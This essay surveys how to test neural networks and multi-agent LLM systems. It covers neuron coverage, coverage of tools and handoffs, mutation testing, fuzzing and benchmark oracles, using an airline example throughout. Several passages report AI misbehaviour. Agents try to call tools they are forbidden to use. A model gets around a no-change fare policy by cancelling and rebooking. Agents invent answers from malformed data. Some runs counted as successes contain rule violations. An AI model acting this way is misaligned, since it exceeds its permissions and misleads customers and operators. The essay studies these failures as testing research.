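### One input can run all of a network's code

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, which are set during training, and adds up the results. In many networks, it then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The same short routine does this for every neuron, so a different input changes the numbers but hardly changes which statements run.

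The comparison with zero is a decision with only one condition, so MC/DC requires only that it be true at least once and false at least once. A single input will normally produce both outcomes, because some neurons have positive totals and others negative ones. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that one randomly chosen input executed all the code in most of the systems tested, while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

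They also describe a car-steering network that correctly turned left on one photograph of a road but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. Both images went through the same multiplications and additions, so testing the first would have covered the code that produced the crash without revealing the error.

An unintended function is just as hard to detect. Pei and colleagues compare a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular number with a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. The program's fault is in its own branch, which a coverage tool would report as unexecuted. The network's mistake comes from the combined effect of weights it also uses for ordinary faces and cars, so there is no separate branch for the tool to report.

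Structural coverage also measures little about the model behind the triage agent. "Please move me to seat 14C" and "Is 14C free?" run through the same routines, even though the model may send one to the seat-booking agent and the other to the wrong specialist. Coverage keeps its usual meaning for the tools and the code that connects the agents, which are separate from the model.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that a neural network can meet the structural coverage objectives of DO-178C, but that meeting them does not indicate how well the tests exercised the network. The control flow is very simple, and the weights determine the behaviour. A training algorithm sets those weights, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace their values to particular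 functions. If engineers found a weight that no test had used, they could not trace it to a requirement or ask a programmer to explain it.

Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows for data that changes how software behaves. But DO-178C then requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they can do for a small table of settings but not for a large network. They show that a network that does not learn in service could still meet the objectives for Level D, where failures have minor effects, largely because Level D does not call for structural coverage or the detailed requirements that a network cannot provide.

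### Counting neurons instead of statements

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the network itself with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the equivalent of statement coverage.

The testing program DeepXplore starts with an input on which several networks trained for the same task agree. It then adjusts the input step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that earlier tests had not. The disagreement acts as the test oracle, since at least one of the networks is probably wrong. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks for tasks such as steering and malware detection. Its inputs had about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones.

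These results don't establish that coverage was responsible for finding the errors, because the program was also searching for disagreements. Pei and colleagues note that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. They included it mainly to keep the program from finding the same underlying fault repeatedly.

Neuron coverage is also easy to satisfy. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100%. Each neuron has to be active only once, in any combination with the others. A hundred neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations, and a test suite could achieve full coverage with a handful of them. A criterion that required all of them would be impossible to satisfy in practice.

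Sun and colleagues looked for a compromise based on MC/DC. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In the version closest to MC/DC, a pair of inputs covers a connection if the earlier neuron changes sign, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron also changes sign. Three other versions replace one or both of these sign changes with a large enough change in value. The criteria can also apply to groups of neurons.

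The analogy with MC/DC is weaker than it looks, because a neuron's value can change a lot without changing sign. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, an earlier neuron goes from 0.4 to −1 and a later one from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as covered. But another neuron in the earlier layer rises from 0 to 2, which does not count as a sign change. Its connection to the later neuron has a weight of −7, so it accounts for the entire −14. If only the first neuron had changed, the later one would have dropped to 0 and kept its sign. The criterion therefore attributes an independent effect to the wrong neuron. MC/DC prevents this error by holding the other conditions fixed.

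Sun and colleagues tested the criteria on ten small networks that recognised handwritten digits with at least 97% accuracy. They looked for adversarial examples, inputs changed so slightly that the correct answer stays the same but the network's answer changes. For the criterion closest to MC/DC, coverage ranged from 87% to 100%, and between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. Their search also kept the two inputs in each pair as similar as possible to find good adversarial examples, so it is hard to tell how much the coverage criterion contributed.

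Other researchers soon proposed more measures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) mentions one based on combinations of active neurons within a layer. Critical evaluations followed almost as quickly. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites six from 2019 to 2024, whose objections include that some measures correlate too weakly with the quality of the model. Most of this work concerned networks that process images.

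### Erroneous and merely noisy text

Ren and colleagues tested the idea on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They describe six models, from the small BERT family to GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with seven billion weights. All are old or small compared with the models in current agents. The six tasks were translation, summarisation and four classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether two questions mean the same thing.

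Ren and colleagues used seven measures. Some count neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold or goes outside the range seen in training. Others divide that range into sections and count how many the tests reach, or measure how neurons vary together. One estimates which neurons influence which others in a few selected layers. Ren and colleagues left out Sun and colleagues' version of MC/DC because of the computation it requires, which grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons.

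In the main experiment, they made two altered copies of each of 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. The noisy copy had small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The erroneous copy had similar changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They added either the noisy or the erroneous copies to the originals and compared the coverage. If coverage is sensitive to errors, the erroneous copies should add clearly more coverage than the noisy ones.

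They added very little more. These are the results for decoder-only models, the design used for most chatbots:

| What the measure counts | Added by noisy copies | Added by erroneous copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold of 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Sections of each neuron's normal range | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Neurons outside their normal range | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
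| Neurons above their normal range | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |
| Causal links between neurons | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32 percentage points across all measures and types of model, although the totals they print beside the results give 0.28. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons they tested, so the measures seem to respond slightly to errors. The causal measure was the most consistent, with a significant difference for all three types of model. But nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new text of any kind, so a tester who saw coverage rise could not tell whether the new tests had found a fault.

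Some coverage measures were already at their maximum on the original texts. At a threshold of 0.25, those texts activated every neuron in BERT. A tester would have recorded full coverage from inputs that the model handled correctly, even though small spelling changes to the same texts were enough to make it fail. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama-2, the same texts gave 97% coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 37% at 0.75, and no requirement specifies which threshold is right.

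The measure of how neurons vary together behaved even less like ordinary coverage. It often fell when the researchers added tests, because new texts that resemble the old ones can reduce the overall variation. A modified version avoids this by ignoring such texts, but its result depends on the order of the tests. Statement coverage cannot fall when a tester adds a test, and its final figure depends only on which statements ran.

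The experiment was limited to errors that the researchers provoked with small changes to the text. Such errors are very different from an agent misreading "She is fine with moving". The researchers also averaged each neuron's activity over the whole text, which may dilute the effect of a single altered word. They suggest that measures designed around the internal workings of transformers might do better.

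### Whether coverage guidance finds more failures

Testers can also use coverage to decide which inputs to try next. Ren and colleagues began with 1,000 texts and altered them at random, for example by replacing words with synonyms. Whenever an altered text raised the coverage without causing an error, the program kept it and altered it again. They counted how many of 10,000 new texts made the classification models fail:

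| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neurons active | 1,604 |
| Neurons outside their normal range | 1,815 |
| Neurons above their normal range | 1,801 |
| All three measures | 2,045 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain from coverage guidance as 4.56%, while its introduction gives 3.35%. The results support the abstract, since the share of failures rose by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. None of the gains in the results match the 3.35% in the introduction.

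The improvement, which Ren and colleagues call slight, amounts to 29% more failures for about four and a half minutes of extra computing. A team searching for faults might well find the extra time worthwhile. Plain neuron coverage contributed almost nothing, since 15 extra failures in 10,000 could easily be due to chance.

The gain may also have a simpler explanation. The guided method could alter the same text several times, while the unguided one apparently altered only the original texts. Each round takes a text further from the original and gives the model another chance to fail. Using three measures together keeps more texts for further rounds, which would explain why the combination did best. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of texts for further rounds but choose them at random.

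### The case for keeping neuron coverage

Defenders of neuron coverage could object that the main experiment sets too high a standard, because ordinary coverage doesn't distinguish failing tests from passing ones either. The line with misplaced brackets in `update_seat` gives a wrong result for some customers and a right one for others. As Chilenski says, finding errors was never the primary purpose of coverage.

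This is a reasonable point about what the experiment measured, but it does not support the stronger claim that high neuron coverage is evidence of thorough testing. Engineers can learn from an uncovered statement by reading it and asking which requirement it serves, but they cannot interpret an inactive neuron this way. The only reason to care whether tests have activated it would therefore be evidence that inactive neurons are associated with undiscovered faults, and the experiment found very little such evidence.

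A more modest defence of coverage is that it helps testers choose varied inputs. Ren and colleagues compared ordinary sets of text with less varied sets, made by slightly altering a small sample many times. The coverage measures ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification configurations, and in 30 of 33 when the sets differed in how many categories of text they included. Ren and colleagues suggest that a team that can label only some of its data could use coverage to select a balanced sample.

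A more varied test set would be useful for the airline, since its agents are sensitive to how customers word their requests. But the comparison used test sets that differed greatly, so counting distinct phrases might have ranked them just as well. Neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internal activations, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. Before adopting neuron coverage, a team would want to know that it selects better tests than simpler, text-based methods.

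A more varied set of requests is also not necessarily more thorough. It may still include no customer who agrees to move if one condition is met. Ordinary coverage can reveal some of these omissions, because the program contains a branch for the overlooked case. A low neuron coverage figure might prompt the tester to add more requests, but the tester can't tell from it what they should be about.

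Experiments on models with known faults could still support the stronger claim. Researchers might train several models to misbehave in particular situations and give them to testers who do not know what those situations are. If test suites with higher coverage found more of the faults than lower-coverage suites of the same size and variety, coverage would measure something useful about thoroughness. The result would have to hold for mistakes that matter in use, such as misreading consent, as well as for minor ones such as misspelt words.

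Understanding what parts of a model do would provide a different kind of evidence. Sun and colleagues defined their criteria for groups of neurons partly because a group might represent a recognisable feature of the input. Suppose researchers could show that a certain group responds when a customer attaches a condition to a request, and that disabling the group makes the agent ignore such conditions. If a test suite never activated that group, engineers could describe the gap in words and write the missing test from the requirement to respect the customer's conditions.

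## Coverage of agents, tools and handoffs

The developers of an agent system write down which agents exist, which tools each one may call and which handoffs are possible. Although engineers can learn little from which neurons a test activates, they can check which of these agents, tools and handoffs the tests have used. Aviation has a comparable check for the connections between software components.

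### Data coupling and control coupling

Tests can execute every statement of two components without exercising a particular connection between them. DO-178C therefore requires a separate check at Levels A to C. The check covers data coupling, in which a component depends on data it does not exclusively control, and control coupling, in which one component influences the execution of another. According to Vector, a supplier of testing tools, developers had to confirm under DO-178B that these dependencies were as intended. Under DO-178C, they must also confirm that requirements-based tests have exercised the dependencies.

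Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, give the example of a cockpit display of the aircraft's speed. One function supplies the value on the ground and another supplies it in flight. If engineers test the ground function by itself and run all the integration tests in flight, every statement may run without anyone testing the display with the ground function. Chilenski and Kurtz recommend covering definition-use pairs, which link a place where one component sets a value to a place where another uses it. The display has two such pairs, so it needs at least one test on the ground and one in flight.

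Their recommendation did not become a standard. Rapita Systems' *Discover Data Coupling & Control Coupling* explains that there are still no accepted criteria for this kind of coverage, so each applicant has to define and justify its own.

Chilenski and Kurtz also discussed a problem that resembles a handoff. In object-oriented software, a single call can run different code depending on the kind of object that receives it. For example, a call to correct a sensor reading may run one routine for a temperature sensor and another for every other sensor. Some researchers proposed testing the call with every kind of object that could receive it, and others proposed testing every routine it could run. Chilenski and Kurtz wrote that there was "no definitive answer yet" on what testing would be adequate.

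The triage agent also picks a receiver from a short list at run time. But in object-oriented code, the object's type determines which routine runs, so a tester who has seen each routine run knows when it will run again. With the triage agent, the tester can see both handoffs and still not know which requests will lead to which.

### Couplings in an agent system

Some couplings in the airline workflow involve only ordinary code. The function that runs during the seat-booking handoff writes a flight number, and `update_seat` reads it. This is a definition-use pair, and a tester can cover it without running a model.

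Other code depends on the model's output, such as the loop that classifies a reply as a final answer, a handoff or a tool call. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, traced this code in ten widely used agent systems and measured how well the developers' own tests covered it. On average, the tests ran 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches. The average mutation score, the share of deliberately inserted faults that make at least one test fail, was 34%. For about a quarter of the inserted faults, the tests ran the faulty code and still passed.

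The tests never reached half of the 700 sampled decisions that depend on model output. Decisions about coordinating the agents' work had the worst coverage, with 14% fully covered, compared with 38% of decisions about tool calls. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they have explicit schemas, while coordination depends on what happened earlier in the run. Their test generator for this code found 122 bugs in the ten systems, 88 of them previously unknown.

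These gaps reflect how developers currently test, and ordinary methods can close them. One of the ten systems, Kimi Code, had 93% line coverage and a mutation score of 71%. Its developers wrote reusable stand-ins for the model that produce realistic replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to make tests repeatable.

The couplings between agents are harder to cover. By default, each agent reads the whole conversation, and any phrase may influence any later choice, which makes it impossible to list the definition-use pairs. Testers can still list the agents, tools and handoffs, but these are closer to control coupling than to data coupling.

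### Thirteen obligations for the airline workflow

Kahani and Bagherzadeh turn that list into a coordination graph. Its nodes are agents and tools. An edge between an agent and a tool marks the tool as allowed or restricted for that agent, and an edge between two agents marks a possible handoff. Software extracts the graph from the workflow's code and derives a set of obligations, each something the tests should show at least once.

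| Criterion | What a test must show | Obligations in the airline workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The agent took part | 3 |
| Allowed tools | The agent called the tool | 2 |
| Restricted tools | The restriction came into play | 4 |
| Handoffs | The first agent passed the task to the second | 4 |

Three agents and two tools make six agent-tool pairs, of which two are allowed and four are restricted. The six pairs, three agents and four handoffs add up to 13.

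For a set of obligations O and a set of tests X, coverage is

Cov(X, O) = (number of obligations in O that at least one test in X shows) / (number of obligations in O),

or 1 if O is empty. Suppose a customer changes seats, asks about baggage and then wants a different seat. If each specialist returns the customer to the triage agent when the subject changes, this one conversation covers all three agents, both allowed tools and all four handoffs. That is nine of the 13 obligations, or 69%.

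The other four need tests of their own. A restricted tool counts as covered only if the record shows a blocked call, a refusal or some other sign that the restriction had an effect. If it were enough that the agent never called the tool, any question about baggage would count as a test of whether the question-answering agent can change seats.

### Ten workflows and 403 obligations

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten public workflows with 49 agents and 47 tools. For each obligation, a language model wrote a customer message intended to produce the required behaviour without naming the agent or tool. The software ran the message through the workflow and checked the record. If the behaviour did not appear, the model received the result and tried again, up to five attempts in total.

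| Obligation | Total | Observed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool called | 65 | 45 | 69% |
| Handoff made | 41 | 31 | 76% |
| Restricted call provoked | 248 | 23 | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for handoffs. The figures above come from its results table, and their totals match its list of obligations. The remaining 49 obligations concern whether each agent took part, and the table has no results for them.

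The tests covered both allowed tools and all four handoffs in the airline workflow. In other workflows, most misses involved agents two handoffs from the start or specialists with overlapping roles. Eleven of the 20 missed tools were in a single investment workflow. Many of the supposed tools there were really handoffs that the test software could not call, so their low coverage reflects the measurement more than the agents.

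The result for restricted tools means something different from the other two. Under the formal definition, a refusal covers the obligation, and a high score means thorough testing. The experiment counted only attempts to call the forbidden tool, so a high score there means that agents often tried to use tools they should not. Six of the ten workflows produced at least one such attempt. In a financial research workflow, for example, a request for a complete, verified answer could lead an agent to call tools meant for a separate verifier.

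The airline workflow scored zero out of four, but the detailed results include one forbidden attempt. During a test designed to make the seat-booking agent use the lookup tool, the triage agent, which is also barred from using that tool, tried to use it instead. The experiment did not count this attempt because it happened during a test of a different agent-tool pair, although the coverage formula allows evidence from any test. The total of 23 may therefore be too low.

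The test software also made these attempts possible by giving agents dummy versions of forbidden tools. In the airline's published code, each agent has only its own tools, so the triage agent has no lookup tool to call. A tester can confirm this by inspecting the agents' tool lists, without running a model. The calls to dummy tools show which restrictions the code needs to enforce, because the agents will not always follow them.

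Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the evaluation only once, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, both to write the messages and to run the agents. A different model might take different routes, which is why Bhardwaj includes the share of intended models tested among AgentAssay's coverage measures. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also simulated the tools, so a question about wifi on the plane would cover the lookup tool without revealing the keyword fault in the real tool.

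### What full coverage would leave open

If a set of tests covered all 13 obligations with real tools, the tester would know that every listed connection can work, but not how reliably the agents use it. One of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's tests was meant to make an assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking agent. The first three messages were differently worded requests for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered them itself. The fourth asked it to reply in Spanish "or connect me with someone who can", and the assistant handed over. The obligation then counted as covered, although three out of four reasonable messages had not led to the handoff.

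This procedure resembles pass@k, where one success in several attempts is enough. If a handoff happened on only 30% of suitable messages, and the attempts were independent, five attempts would produce it at least once 83% of the time. The same calculation makes the restricted-tool results less reassuring, because an agent that made a forbidden call on 10% of the tempting messages would make none across five of them 59% of the time.

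Huo and colleagues note that no widely accepted standard exists for when agent tests are sufficient, and that any measure has to allow for behaviour that varies between runs. One remedy is to require a success rate for each obligation. Thirty successes in 30 varied requests would put its failure rate below about 10%. The ten workflows have 155 agents, allowed tools and handoffs in total, so this would take at most 4,650 runs, and fewer where one run covers several obligations. That is practical for workflows of this size.

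A higher success rate would still not measure the content of each exchange. In a further experiment on the airline workflow, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools return errors or malformed data. A test passed if the agent tried the tool, the program did not crash, and the customer received a substantial reply without the raw error message. Every test passed, even though the agent sometimes made up a plausible answer when it received malformed data. An invented baggage allowance would meet all these conditions. So would the summary "She is fine with moving", because the same handoff and tool call occur whether the customer loses her aisle seat or gets the seat she wanted.

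Coverage also depends on what the graph includes. An agent and a tool with no declared relationship create no test obligation. This did not affect the experiment, because all 313 agent-tool pairs in the ten workflows were marked as either allowed or restricted. But the graph has no mark for a forbidden handoff. The airline's two specialists should not transfer customers directly to each other, for example, but the graph creates no obligation to test that. It also omits indirect routes, such as one agent changing a shared record that another reads later.

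### Inserting faults to check the tests

Tests may use every connection and still miss a fault in one. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) measured this using 1,084 faulty versions of the same ten workflows. The changes included deleting a handoff, allowing a restricted tool and swapping two agents' instructions. Each test ran three times, and a fault counted as detected if at least two runs differed from the original workflow's usual behaviour. The whole study took 29,601 runs.

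| Tests included | Changes in tools or handoffs detected | Forbidden calls detected |
|---|---|---|
| Agents within two handoffs of the start, and their allowed tools | 72% | 56% |
| One or two per agent | 56% | 50% |
| A random tenth of the obligations | 49% | 40% |
| Every obligation | 100% | 100% |

The smaller test sets represent common testing habits, and they often missed forbidden calls because few of their tests put an agent in a situation where it was likely to make one. This is good evidence for testing restrictions deliberately.

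The full set scores 100% in the last row by definition, because the researchers counted only faults that at least one of its tests could detect. For changes in tools or handoffs, that was 983 of the 1,084 faults (91%). Some of the other faults may have made no difference to behaviour. But in 11 of the 47 cases where the researchers deleted an agent's instruction text, the full set showed no change in which tools the agents called or where they sent the task. Most of the inserted faults were also changes to the graph itself, which these tests were designed to exercise. The results therefore show how much fault detection a team loses by leaving tests out, but not how many realistic misunderstandings the full set would catch.

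### FLARE and the space of possible behaviour

Tests that cover each handoff once can still miss many of the orders in which handoffs can occur. In the airline workflow, a customer who makes five requests in a row can take 32 routes between the two specialists, and one who makes ten can take 1,024. In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) try to measure coverage of whole routes and of the tasks inside each agent.

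FLARE first has a language model read the system's code and instructions and write a specification of what each agent should do, which tools it should use, how the agents depend on each other and when the work should end. The model also makes two lists of behaviours for tests to explore. The first contains the permitted orders of agents. In ShortsMaker, a program that produces short videos, the script writer must come first and the director last. The voice actor and graphic designer could work in either order between them, but the program's settings permit only one. The second list contains each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns, continuing after the work is finished, and drifting from the assigned task.

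The software then uses fuzzing, running a program on many automatically varied inputs to look for failures. It varies the temperature, the model behind an agent and, where the design allows it, the starting order of the agents. The software is more likely to reuse variations that reach new behaviour. A language model matches each run to the listed behaviours, and two others compare the run with the specification and try to agree on whether the run failed.

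FLARE starts with varied user requests but does not change them during fuzzing, because a changed request might need a different expected result. Its tests therefore miss much of the variation that matters to the airline, whose customers can word the same request in many ways.

Hui and colleagues tested 16 applications of between 80 and 550 lines, built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework. FLARE covered 97% of the permitted routes and 91% of the listed agent behaviours. It found five crashes and 56 other failures:

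- 25 in which an agent did its task wrongly or not at all
- 16 involving tools
- 11 in which the system stopped too early or failed to stop
- 4 in which agents acted in the wrong order

In one case from the first group, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed listings in Milan. In ShortsMaker, the director was supposed to make the video and then end the job, but a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the director could never give the final signal and the program kept looping. This is a typical integration fault because the setting and the director's instructions are each reasonable but conflict with each other.

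Three older fuzzing tools found only crashes, between two and six each. FLARE found more failures, mainly because it could recognise failures that did not crash the program. Coverage explains little of the difference. One of the older tools, which varied the user's requests, covered 90% of the agent behaviours, almost as many as FLARE. Both covered 100% in every application when the three kinds of misbehaviour were excluded.

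A second comparison supports the same conclusion. When Hui and colleagues replaced FLARE's original model, GPT-4.1, with Gemini 3 Pro, coverage fell to 91% of routes and 82% of agent behaviours, but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. Coverage is hard to compare between the two models because each drew up its own list of what to cover. A system that never misbehaved also could not reach 100% coverage of agent behaviours.

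Human reviewers judged 61 of the specification's 64 parts correct for the 16 applications. But they were checking whether it matched the developers' code and instructions. If the developers had forgotten a requirement, FLARE would have had no basis for testing it.

### What an uncovered handoff tells engineers

The coordination graph restores one important use of structural coverage, which is to show engineers what they forgot to test. If no test covers the handoff from the question-answering agent back to the triage agent, a tester can see at once that the test suite lacks a case where a customer asks about baggage and then wants a new seat.

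Testers can also use the graph to find functions that nobody asked for, but only if they write their tests from the requirements, as aviation engineers do. Suppose a developer mistakenly gives the question-answering agent access to `update_seat`. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software would treat `update_seat` as an allowed tool, generate a message that leads the agent to use it, and report the obligation as covered. Tests based on the airline's requirements would probably leave the connection uncovered, and someone would then ask why it exists.

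Unlike full coverage of ordinary code, full coverage of the graph gives engineers little confidence that the system does nothing beyond its requirements. A workflow that respects customers' conditions and one that ignores them can have the same agents, tools and handoffs, so both can score 13 out of 13 for coverage.

Testers could set a stricter requirement by borrowing an idea from MC/DC. For each important choice, they could require two requests that differ in one relevant respect and should lead to different actions. For example, suppose no seat beside a customer's son is free. If the customer says "I'm fine with moving", the agent may offer 17E. If the customer says "I'm fine with moving if I can sit next to my son", the agent should go back to the customer. In ordinary code, the conditions to vary are written in the program, but for an agent, testers would have to work them out from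 the requirements and decide for each pair what the agent ought to do.

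## Open-ended tasks and the problem of deciding what is correct

To test whether the airline's agents respect a customer's condition, a tester has to think of the condition and then decide what the agents should do about it. Either step can fail on its own. Testers may never think of a customer who wants a second seat for a cello, although the right response is easy to look up. They will all think of a customer who asks "Is 14C free?", but they may disagree about whether the agent should only answer or also offer the seat.

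The established way to handle unforeseen situations in safety engineering is to state the conditions under which a system may operate and collect evidence for those conditions. Safety engineers have had less practice with disputes over which answer is correct, because written requirements usually settle what a flight-control computer should do.

### Conditions with known bounds

Engineers state these conditions in an operational design domain, with a range for each one that matters. Car makers use the term for the conditions that the whole vehicle must handle. In aviation it has a narrower meaning, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The European regulator EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and reserves "operational design domain" for a more detailed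 description of what a machine-learning component will encounter. Developers use that description to check whether their data are complete and representative, and to define what the component should do with inputs outside the domain.

Suppose an aircraft carries a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. Its domain might cover distance from the runway, angle of descent, sideways offset, time of day and visibility. If engineers divide each of these five variables into four bands, they can collect test images for all 1,024 combinations. The results support claims only about the conditions tested, so if none of the images shows snow, the pilots must not rely on the detector when it snows. Similarly, the makers of an automated car might limit it to dry motorways in daylight, and design it to hand over to the driver or stop safely when it starts to rain.

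A domain can also include limits on what a system is permitted to do. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move through a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital bars it from the corridor at certain hours. Guarantees that depend on the domain do not apply outside it.

Even inside a well-defined domain, things happen that nobody listed. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a car braking hard because its camera system mistakes a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers test the car and then improve the design or restrict the domain until the risk is acceptable. They look for unknown ones by driving long distances, varying simulated scenarios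 at random and studying what could confuse the sensors. Each one they find joins the known group. They can never show that none are left, so they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low and keep looking after the car goes on sale.

### Writing a domain for the airline workflow

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general. A first attempt for the airline workflow might look like this:

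| Condition | Limit | How software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Has a booking on a flight that has not left | Look up the booking |
| Seat map | Less than a minute old | Read the time of the last update |
| Conversation | At most 20 messages | Count them |
| Subject | Seats, baggage or wifi | Interpret the messages |

The first three limits work much like a limit on visibility. The limit on subject differs because only a person or a model can tell whether a message is within it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested how well language models with an assigned purpose accept suitable requests and refuse others. All the models performed poorly, although extra reminders in the prompt improved their refusals substantially. Newer models may do better, but the airline would still have to measure how often its agents correctly judge whether a message is within their domain.

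Even perfect recognition would not limit what the tests have to cover. A question about a seat could come from the mother who will move if she can sit next to her son, a customer who wants to be far from a passenger she names, or one who asks if he can sit in an exit row after knee surgery. Engineers can sample each band of visibility, but they have no similar scale for sampling requests.

The airline could instead follow ISO 21448 and look for new kinds of request in real conversations. A formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next conversation will be of a new kind. If staff sort n conversations into kinds, and N₁ kinds occur exactly once, that chance is about N₁/n. With 10,000 conversations and 150 kinds that occur once, the chance is about 1.5%. But the estimate depends on how finely the staff sort. If they put every request to sit near a relative into one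 kind, they will count the mother's message as familiar and overlook her condition.

Agents also create situations through the steps they choose. The τ²-bench test, for example, has agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. Its airline policy forbids changes to flights on basic economy tickets. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model found two ways round this rule. It cancelled the booking and made a new one with the desired dates, or it upgraded the customer to a higher class that allows changes and then changed the flight. Each step was within the letter of the policy.

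A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, so engineers can study how each action might cause harm. An agent with tools for cancelling and booking flights can use them in any order. If it cancels first and the new flight sells out before it can book, the customer has no flight. Testers would not find that hazard by listing the kinds of request customers make.

### When several answers are acceptable

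The correct response in the benchmark was to refuse these changes, so both workarounds were scored as failures. It was unclear whether the agent had acted correctly, even though its actions were fully visible, and Anthropic's own assessments were mixed. The system card described a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the model's launch announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure" because nobody had anticipated this way of helping.

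Software testers call the difficulty of deciding whether a result is correct the test oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the correct result may be unknown, ambiguous or impractical to work out. For a control surface, the expected result is an angle with a small tolerance. When asked "Is seat 14C free?", an agent could acceptably answer yes, answer yes and offer the seat, or ask for a confirmation number first. The expected result is therefore a set of acceptable behaviours, and a test should pass if the agent does any of them.

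Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", and note that what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. This problem is separate from random variation. Even if an agent gave the same reply every time, several replies would still be acceptable, and testers would need to know whether the agent's reply was one of them.

Since nobody can list every acceptable behaviour for an open-ended task, testers use checks that approximate the list. A check can wrongly accept behaviour, which hides hazards, or wrongly reject it, which wastes effort and tempts testers to relax the check.

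### Checking actions and records

The simplest substitute is a forbidden-state check, which excludes certain results without fully defining the set of correct ones. After every run of the airline workflow, ordinary code could confirm that no seat has two passengers and that no child is in an exit row. The check misses any failure that isn't on its list. Moving the mother to 17E violates neither rule, and an agent that does nothing passes every time.

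Like contracts on tool calls, such rules can block an action before it happens. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that derives the rules from written policies. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, blocking forbidden calls made agents more reliable, because an agent whose call was blocked could try something else. The chance of succeeding five times in a row, divided by the chance of succeeding once, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. On retail tasks, the checks made no significant difference.

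A final-state check is stricter, because the tester specifies the whole result. If a customer asks for seat 14C, the database should end up with that customer in 14C and nothing else changed. The result doesn't depend on how the agent phrased its replies or the order in which it worked, so many different conversations can pass. τ²-bench computes the expected state by running a reference solution on a fresh copy of the database.

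These checks can miss errors. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 146 airline and banking tasks by introducing small errors into the reference solutions, such as leaving out a step. The checks caught every error on 89 tasks and about half the errors on another 33. In the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also produces the right final state. For 23 of those, the benchmark checked nothing else and gave such an agent full marks.

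An agent can also reach the right state in the wrong way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for broken rules and false statements in runs that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, had counted as successes. These are the results for its airline tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% |
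| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% |

The violations were forbidden actions, misstatements of policy, or invented prices, and a language model identified them. The researchers read all 131 airline cases it flagged and agreed with about 94%. They did not report a similar check of the runs it cleared, so the true number of violations could be higher.

Final-state checks can also reject good work. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate alternatives. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found no such case, but they derived their alternatives from the reference solution, so they would have missed a customer service agent who solved the problem differently. Anthropic corrected a range of errors in the airline tasks, including the treatment of workarounds. Before the corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had almost the same score, at 70.1% and 70.0%.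 Afterwards, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%.

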